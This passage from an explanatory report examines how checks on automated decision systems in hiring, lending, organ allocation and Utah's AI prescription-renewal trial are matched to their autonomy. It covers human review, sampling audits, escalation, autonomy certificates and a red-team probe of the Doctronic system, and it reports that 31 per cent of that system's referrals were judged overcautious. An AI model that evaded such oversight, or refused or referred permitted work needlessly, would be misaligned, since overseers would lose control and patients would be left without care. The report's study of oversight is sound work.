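In the best-known private case, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, because Mobley alleged that they had given Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

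In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, which let other applicants learn of the case and join it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday's tools treat older people worse.

If the agency ruling stands, vendors will have a direct reason to test their own products, which New York's Local Law 144 doesn't give them. The case also exposes a gap in that law, which requires audits for race and sex but not age. An employer could post perfect ratios for a tool that rejected most applicants over 40.

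## Frameworks that match checks to autonomy

New York's Local Law 144 either covers a hiring tool or doesn't. Other frameworks call for stricter checks as people become less involved in individual cases, because errors then reach applicants sooner and more of them go uncorrected.

Suppose a lender's model makes 1,000 decisions a day and 50 are wrong. Reviewers notice 60 per cent of the errors in the files they check. The table follows the 50 errors at three of the four steps of autonomy. (When a model only informs, the count depends on how closely loan officers follow its score.)

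| Step | Stopped before the applicant hears | Reversed afterwards | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Decides with review | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Decides alone, with a 2 per cent sample | 0 | fewer than 1 | more than 49 |

Reviewers' corrections also warn the lender when something changes. If a faulty update doubled the errors, reviewers who check every file would find 60 a day instead of 30, and the lender would notice almost at once. Reviewers who check a 2 per cent sample would find about six a week instead of three, and the lender might take weeks to be sure anything had changed. A lender that relies on a sample therefore needs evidence from before launch, more frequent measurements afterwards, and sources other than its reviewers, such as matched tests and repayment records.

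Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use the same reasoning to argue that if people have fewer chances to correct errors, the organisation should also limit what the system can do. A lender could let its model send approvals on its own but only draft rejections, which a person would check and send.

### Scales of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces scales of autonomy to the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels in 1978 for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry later adopted its own levels for driving automation.

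*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The scale was written for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The examples in the table apply the scale to a loan application.

| User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and asks for help | An officer asks the agent to summarise a payslip |
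| Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over | The officer checks income while the agent checks debts |
| Consultant | Gives advice while the agent leads | The agent asks the officer which debts to count |
| Approver | Signs off important actions and helps if the agent gets stuck | The agent prepares a rejection and the officer approves it |
| Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent sends the rejection |

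The scale makes fine distinctions among systems that work closely with a person, but it has no level for a system whose decisions a person checks and can reverse afterwards, an arrangement common in lending and hiring.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still ask permission before every action. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below that level. The body would then run its own private tests. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

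The proposed tests first give the agent a set of tasks with no help, then add human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. Its autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. This is a doubtful measure for auditing, because it mixes autonomy with competence. An agent that rejects loan applicants on its own, and does it badly, would fail the first round and could get a low autonomy rating. An auditor would want it to get a high rating, since a system that acts alone and makes many mistakes needs the most checking.

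### What a system can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this confusion in *Separating Capability from Permission* by using two scales. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when a person calls it, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a person does the work and calls on the agent, to A5, where the organisation sets policies and the agent acts within them. The same distinction applies to staff, since a loan officer may be able to assess a million-dollar mortgage and still need a manager's signature.

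To set the level, an organisation first assesses capability, which determines the highest level of autonomy allowed. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the organisation moves down one level and assesses the risk again. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

Zheng and colleagues, who work for ExxonMobil, describe two of the company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rated its capability C4 but limited its autonomy to A3, under which a person supervises and approves important repairs, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but it may only give advice (A2) because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is hard to undo. The company can move the data system from A3 back to A2 without reassessing its capability.

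Both examples are plausible uses of the method, but neither shows that it worked. The paper gives no error or accident figures from before and after, and leaves evaluation to future work.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government already has binding rules that get stricter as risk rises. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, sorts systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. The table lists some of the duties in the directive's 2023 version.

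| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible and permanent |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
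| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain also grows with the seriousness of the decision. For the least serious decisions, a department can publish a general explanation of common results. For more serious ones, it has to give its reasons to each person it refuses. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

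Under Canada's approach, unlike Feng's and Zheng's, the department starts with the stakes of the decision, and these limit how autonomous the system may be. A system used for level III decisions may not decide alone, however many tests it passes.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that departments use to find their level. Its 65 questions on risk are worth up to 169 points. Up to 52 of those points concern impact, including how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. A score above 50 per cent means level III, and a score above 75 per cent means level IV. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and earning at least 80 per cent of those points lowers a department's risk score by 15 per cent.

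That discount can lower a project's level. A project with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which is level III. The discount cuts this to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which would put the project in level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower rating. An auditor should check those answers first.

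The directive defines its scope better than New York's law does. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies both to systems that make the final decision and to those that give an officer a score or a summary. The guide lists tools that filter CVs before interviews as an example. But the directive binds only about 97 federal institutions, not private lenders or employers.

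### European law and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, distinguishes only between decisions based solely on automated processing and those in which a person takes part. If a solely automated decision would have a legal or similarly significant effect, a company may make it only under certain conditions, such as the affected person's consent or necessity for a contract. The restriction doesn't apply when a person takes part, so companies have an incentive to add someone who approves whatever the system proposes.

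The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores of how likely people are to repay. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the harm came from lenders who used the score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

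Officially, SCHUFA only gave lenders information, but the court looked at how lenders used the score. The court didn't specify how strong the score's influence must be, but an auditor could help measure it. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants below a certain score, the score may be determining those decisions. The auditor could check by comparing them with decisions that officers made before seeing the score.

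The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The European Commission proposed weakening the EU's version in a wider package of changes, but member states left the weakening out of a draft compromise, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi.

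European guidance is more graduated than Article 22. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises matching oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures for high-risk uses and lighter ones for other uses.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions it can take. The action-space depends on which systems the agent can reach and whether it can change records or only read them. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA gives four levels of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues.

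For example, a lender might have two agents that work without approval. One reads applications and writes summaries for staff. The other can reject an applicant and report the rejection to a credit agency. Both have the same autonomy, but a mistake by the second does more harm and takes longer to undo. Safin and Balta add that having a manager approve an action doesn't make it easier to reverse. To make errors reversible, an organisation has to change the action itself, for instance by having the agent save a draft.

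IMDA accepts that people can't watch every step of every agent. It recommends that they approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, and that organisations regularly audit whether this human approval still works. It issued version 1.5 of its framework in June 2026. According to LatticeFlow AI's summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA advises in the new version tracking override rates and review times, and blocking an action when no one is available to approve it.

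An agent can also decide when to refer a case to a human reviewer. Safin and Balta call this escalation, and distinguish it from a checkpoint, where the agent always stops at the same step. Escalation saves reviewers' time but depends on the agent detecting which cases it can't handle reliably. An auditor's sample has to include cases the agent didn't refer, because any it handled wrongly but with confidence will be among them.

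### One lender at four steps

These frameworks mostly let each organisation set its own numbers. The table uses methods from earlier sections to give one possible plan for a lender with 10,000 loan applications a month. A "serious error" here is one a second officer can recognise from the file, such as a misread income that changed the decision. In the rows on evidence and access, each step adds to the one before.

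| | Informs | Recommends | Decides with review | Decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before launch | Predicted and actual default rates for each group | Matched tests, and planted errors to test reviewers | 300 recommendations in a row with no serious error | 3,000 decisions in a row with no serious error, and an outside audit |
| Cases a person checks | All, because officers decide | All, before the applicant hears | All, within two working days | A random 5 per cent, plus referrals and appeals |
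| How often the lender compares groups | Yearly | Every three months | Monthly | Weekly |
| Auditor's access | Outputs and officers' decisions | Data and documents | Full logs, with times | The model itself |
| What moves it back a step | Predictions wrong for one group (the lender withdraws the score) | Reviewers miss more than half of the planted errors | More than 5 per cent of checks are late | Three serious errors in a month's sample |

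By the rule of three, these clean runs rule out error rates above 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively, provided the checkers notice every serious error. The lender counts the cases while a person is still checking every one, so each step supplies evidence for the next. A trial of AI prescription renewals in Utah uses similar stages.

At 10,000 applications a month, the lender would collect 3,000 decisions in about nine days. It shouldn't give the model more autonomy that quickly, because repayment takes months or years to observe, and a model can pass every file check and still predict repayment poorly.

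The trigger for moving back needs some arithmetic. A monthly sample of 5 per cent contains 500 cases. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.1 per cent, which the lender has accepted, the chance of finding at least one in a month is

$$1-0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

A rule triggered by a single error would therefore send an acceptable system back about four months in ten. With a threshold of three errors, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1.4 per cent a month. If the error rate rises to 1 per cent, the sample will contain three or more errors about 88 per cent of the time. But a rise to 0.5 per cent would go undetected in more than half the months, so the lender should also add up errors over several months. One error that causes serious harm might justify moving back immediately, whatever the count.

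This plan requires the most evidence at the step where people check the fewest cases, but it may still save time. At five minutes a file, checking 10,000 applications a month takes about 830 hours. If the model decides alone and refers 1,000 cases, staff check 1,500 files in 125 hours, plus any appeals. The lender can use some of the 700 hours saved for matched tests and an outside audit.

### Automating only the clear cases

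A system can operate at different levels of autonomy for different cases. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) designed one for donated kidneys that would settle clear cases and refer the rest. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Organ procurement organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but this means passing over higher-priority patients.

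The system predicts the chance $p$ that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping it in sequence risks waste, with an expected cost of $1-p$. Moving it out of sequence may be unfair for no benefit, with an expected cost of $\beta p$, where $\beta$ is how bad an unnecessary move is compared with losing a kidney. Staying in sequence is the better choice if

$$1-p \le \beta p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

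The researchers set $\beta$ at 0.5, so the threshold is two thirds. Two simple models each give a range for $p$ with 99 per cent confidence. A model recommends an action only if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the range is 0.56 to 0.79, for example, the model abstains. The system defers a kidney when both models abstain or recommend opposite actions.

The researchers tested it on past records of 21,574 kidneys. They had no doctors to judge the deferred cases, so they used a more complex model instead.

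| Result | Kidneys | Share | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models recommend the same action | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the first model is certain | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the second model is certain | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4%, by the complex model |

The system settled 93.5 per cent of cases, but it probably should have settled fewer. When only one model was certain, the recommendation was right only slightly more than half the time. The complex model was right more often than that on the cases the system had deferred as too difficult. A more cautious version would act only when both models agree, which would still cover 79.4 per cent of the kidneys.

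Because both models consist of readable rules, people can check the rules instead of the cases. A typical rule might send a kidney out of sequence if the donor's creatinine is above a certain level, which is a sign of poor kidney function. The settled cases depended on only 113 rules, so a clinician could review every rule instead of 21,574 separate organs.

Pollack and colleagues tried this with an AI agent built on GPT-6, which compared the rules with 18 research papers and two official documents. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors for interpretation and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with sudden kidney injury, and recent studies suggest that transplants from such donors can do as well as others. This concentration is not surprising, because the researchers had told the agent to prioritise such rules. If the agent's advice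 was sound, 81 per cent of all the kidneys would remain eligible for automation.

This kind of audit could catch a mistake that accuracy measures miss. For example, doctors may have refused good kidneys for years because of an outdated belief, and a model that predicts their refusals perfectly will repeat their mistake. But the method works only for models that people can read as rules, and a sound rule can still give a bad result if someone enters the wrong creatinine level.

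The system would have flagged 1,920 of 2,738 discarded kidneys of better quality for offers out of sequence, but the study doesn't show that it would save kidneys. The researchers excluded donors whose kidneys were actually offered that way, so the data can't show how often such offers succeed. They describe their audit by a language model as a proof of concept.

### The level on paper and in practice

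All of these schemes fail if the organisation misjudges the tool's level of autonomy. The official role of the pymetrics models was to recommend applicants, and on average they recommended 58 per cent of those who applied for a position. If recruiters read every recommended application and none of the others, a person saw more than half of all cases but none of the rejections, so the tool made recommendations about some applicants and rejected the rest on its own.

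An auditor should therefore measure the level of autonomy separately for favourable and unfavourable results. The simplest measure is the share of rejected files that anyone opened before the rejection took effect. If people did open them, the auditor can plant errors to find out whether they were checking. When the measured level is higher than the official one, the stricter duties should apply.

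A graduated scheme also gives organisations an incentive to understate how autonomous their systems are. A lender that faces an outside audit only when its model decides alone can avoid the audit by assigning one employee to approve 1,000 decisions a day. Canada's directive reduces this incentive because a department has to assess its system's impact whether or not an officer makes the final decision.

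### Is autonomy the right thing to scale by?

Autonomy may matter less than the number of people affected and how badly an error hurts them. A rough formula for a system's total harm is

$$H = N \times e \times u \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions, $e$ the error rate, $u$ the share of errors nobody corrects and $h$ the average harm of an uncorrected error. Autonomy mainly affects $u$. In the example at the start of this section, that share rises from 40 per cent to about 99 per cent when the lender stops reviewing every case, so harm increases about 2.5 times. The number of decisions can easily differ a thousandfold between two systems, and so can the harm of an error.

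The cost-based health model supports this objection. It only made recommendations to doctors about most of its candidates, yet health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. A scheme based on autonomy alone would have called for light checks on this model and heavier ones on a program that assigns interview times without human involvement.

Liu and colleagues respond by making autonomy one of 12 dimensions of risk, alongside reversibility and the scale of potential harm. Each gets a score from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the system in the highest tier. This prevents an average from hiding a serious risk, since one 3 and eleven 1s average only 1.17. But the rule may be too strict to be useful. Legally protected data also scores 3, so a lender's model would probably land in the top tier even if it only informed decisions, and the tiers would no longer distinguish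 the four steps.

Autonomy also isn't independent of the other factors. When a lender's officers must approve each loan, their time limits $N$, and a system that decides alone removes that limit. The best compromise seems to be letting the stakes and the number of people affected determine how much checking a system gets, and letting autonomy determine what kind. A high-stakes system that only makes recommendations needs tests of the people who review them, while one that decides alone needs larger samples and alarms that go off sooner.

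Moving a system back a step can also make its decisions worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intervention sometimes lowers the quality of an agent's work, so a lender should know how its reviewers perform before it relies on them as the fallback.

No published study appears to show that scaling checks to autonomy reduces harm. Feng and colleagues only propose their certificates, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate their scoring on an illustrative example. Canada's directive has been in force for years, but its published assessments describe expected risks, so they can't be used to compare wrong decisions before and after it took effect. The argument for scaled checks rests on calculations about uncorrected errors and on experiments with reviewers.

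A lender with many branches could test the idea by randomly assigning half of them to a fixed level of review and half to a graduated plan, with the same total staff time, and counting the serious errors still uncorrected after 30 days. For a fair count, independent officers would need to re-examine a random sample of files from both groups without knowing which plan each branch had followed.

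## A staged trial in Utah of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system built by the company Doctronic. The state is running this as a trial, with a plan to give the system more autonomy in three phases. The system covers about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, and patients pay $4 per renewal.

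Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of such rules for a company that wants to test a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. The Office, the state's licensing division and the company signed it in October 2025, although the title still includes the word "draft". The agreement lasts 12 months, and the Office may extend it once by up to 12 more. Injured patients keep their right to sue.

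In its application, Doctronic relied mainly on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. But urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so the state had little evidence about renewals before the trial began.

### How a renewal works

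A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it authorises a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

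The system must refer a case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription for a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a doctor. If the system can't read the label or match the patient's name to it, it rejects the request and gives the patient an e-mail address for technical support. Even in the first phase, no doctor sees that rejection unless the patient asks for a doctor.

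### The three phases

The phases correspond closely to three of the four steps of autonomy.

| Phase | Patients covered | What a doctor reviews | Step of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Recommends |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Decides with review |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, plus referred cases | Decides alone |

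The first quota in the signed agreement covers the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. Medical Economics (2026) instead put it at 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gave a similar account in November. The agreement lists nine drug classes, so counting by class would require 2,250 reviews before phase two and give much more protection to people who take less common drugs. The Office can amend the plan in writing and may have adopted this stricter count later.

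The agreement also sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, although state officials have since written that they must happen "soon after" the prescription. A few extra days on the drug before a review could be dangerous for someone who takes a blood thinner and has started to bleed, though they will rarely matter for someone on a familiar blood pressure drug.

Doctronic must measure its system's performance before moving to the next phase, but the agreement sets no passing scores. In phase one, it measures the share of requests the system approves, how often doctors agree with the system, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds speed and customer satisfaction. The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before each move but doesn't define this in numbers.

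The Office can demand a plan if Doctronic breaks its obligations, and can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason. But no set number of errors would return the system to the previous phase. The lack of a fixed threshold leaves regulators free to respond to something unexpected, but also open to pressure from a company that wants to move to the next phase.

Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed with each type of decision. Separating the agreement rates is sensible because a single rate could hide a system that approves too many requests. The company must also supply a random sample of cases and report complaints and any harm it learns of. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, officials meet each company in the programme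 monthly to discuss the data.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the remaining 9 per cent, the reviewing doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. This is a milder disagreement than finding that the renewal was wrong.

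Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 per cent agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that this is the share of cases in which at least one doctor approved the renewal. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and usually approved it. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 cases.

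| What the system did | What the doctors thought | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Referred the case | The referral was warranted | 193 |
| Referred the case | The referral was overcautious | 87 |

Second opinions could only raise the agreement rate, because they went only to cases the first doctor had questioned. If two doctors each objected to 9 per cent of renewals at random, at least one of them would still approve $1-0.09^2$, or 99 per cent. The first doctor's 91 per cent is therefore the fairer figure for agreement.

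Officials later told the Medical Licensing Board that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI* slides). The five-month percentages alone can't establish this. To compare the two rates, the state would need second opinions on a random sample of all the recommendations, including those the first doctor accepted.

Doctors judged 69 per cent of the referrals warranted and the rest overcautious. The Office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A retuned system would need new evidence, but the agreement's phases include no rule for restarting the count after an update.

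Fierce Healthcare called the sample small but gave only percentages. A later count, from records that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic cited, shows 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26 per cent, so the 72 per cent probably covers only requests that reached a recommendation. The five-month results are probably based on a few hundred renewals at most.

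### What agreement with doctors can show

The doctors who reviewed the system worked for Doctronic. They questioned one in 11 of its recommendations, which is some evidence that they weren't approving everything automatically. But nobody has reported planting errors to find out how many they would catch, and reviewers in other experiments often followed wrong advice.

The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the system didn't ask about it, both the system and the doctor could approve the drug, and their agreement would count as a success. A reviewer would need the patient's full medical record or a fresh interview to detect such errors.

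Even perfect agreement would not show that patients did well. To judge that, the state needs to know whether they had side effects, went to hospital or missed fewer doses than people who renewed in the usual way. Doctronic has to report harm only if it becomes aware of it, which may often not happen. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves it to patients to tell their regular doctor about a renewal. A doctor who treats a side effect may therefore not know that Doctronic was involved, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

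About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

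Given these reports, frequent serious harm is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about rare harm. By the $3/n$ bound, even 600 renewals without a serious incident would be consistent with a rate as high as one in 200, assuming that someone would have noticed every incident. If spread evenly over the drug list, 600 renewals would be about three per drug. Because a doctor checked each renewal first, the result applies to the system with its reviewers, not to the system alone.

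Phase three would remove most of that protection. If the system performed as it did in the first five months, it would send 720 renewals for every 1,000 cases, including 65 that a doctor would have questioned. Reviewing a sample of 5 to 10 per cent would find about three to six of those, after the prescriptions had gone out. Most may be harmless, as Doctronic's risk ratings suggest, but someone other than Doctronic should confirm that before the state relies on it.

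### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They objected that they had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

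The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the system had to ask about the things the board listed, and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates and comment on future proposals. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

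The officials' last point is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which was what would happen when doctors stopped approving each renewal. The American College of Physicians stated the objection more precisely, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable. That would still allow the trial to continue and produce such evidence.

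Two weeks after its reply, the state conceded part of the board's argument. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed but not laboratory results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. It added that this information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is the Doctronic system's main use.

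The Office nevertheless decided against requiring full records. It argued that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny too, since doctors work through queues of requests and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from their own records. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude many of the people the service could help most. Instead, the Office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if patients decline.

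AI renewals should be compared with ordinary practice, but nobody has measured how they differ. The state could have other doctors review a sample of conventional renewals in the same way and record how often they ask for more information. If they also did so in 9 per cent of cases, the board's case would be much weaker.

The Office's argument that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring is less convincing. The list includes metformin and statins, and the Office wrote in the same memorandum that recent test results are relevant for both.

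The Office also proposed stricter rules for the riskiest drugs. It wanted Doctronic to stop renewing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and to ask about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients on those three would also need to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current test results on file. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals.

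The state's later slides list updated terms and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot. Critics and officials had found the problems behind these changes by reading the terms and the drug list. They could not have found either problem from a 91 per cent agreement rate.

### From the summer to December 2026

Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to a July Associated Press story, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). But the trial was still in phase one seven months after it began, and there appears to have been no announcement of phase two by early December. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, but Doctronic was still operating under an agreement on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended it.

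The independent review had begun by the summer. According to the state's slides, it is meant to validate the data Doctronic reports. No results appear to be public yet. Checking the data would help show whether the company miscounted or its doctors were lenient, but it would not measure patients' health unless the reviewers also traced what happened to the patients.

The state has approved other trials. One, with Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs and also requires a doctor to review the first 250 requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, that system must hand a patient over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

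In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). This is an improvement on starting with only the company's own reviewers.

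The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because it lets Nolla Health use AI to write a patient's first prescription, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). In a renewal, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. None of that is true of a first prescription, so Doctronic's results are little evidence that Nolla's system is safe.

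On 24 November, the Office published a draft bill for the 2027 legislative session that would write some of these distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the bill's three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Doctronic's three phases would probably fall into these classes in the same order.

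Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, so completing phase three would not entitle the company to renew prescriptions permanently. No such agreement could waive malpractice liability.

The draft counts review as meaningful only if a clinician assesses the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count. Review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time would not count either, so even phase one would qualify as assistive only if Doctronic's doctors had enough time for each renewal.
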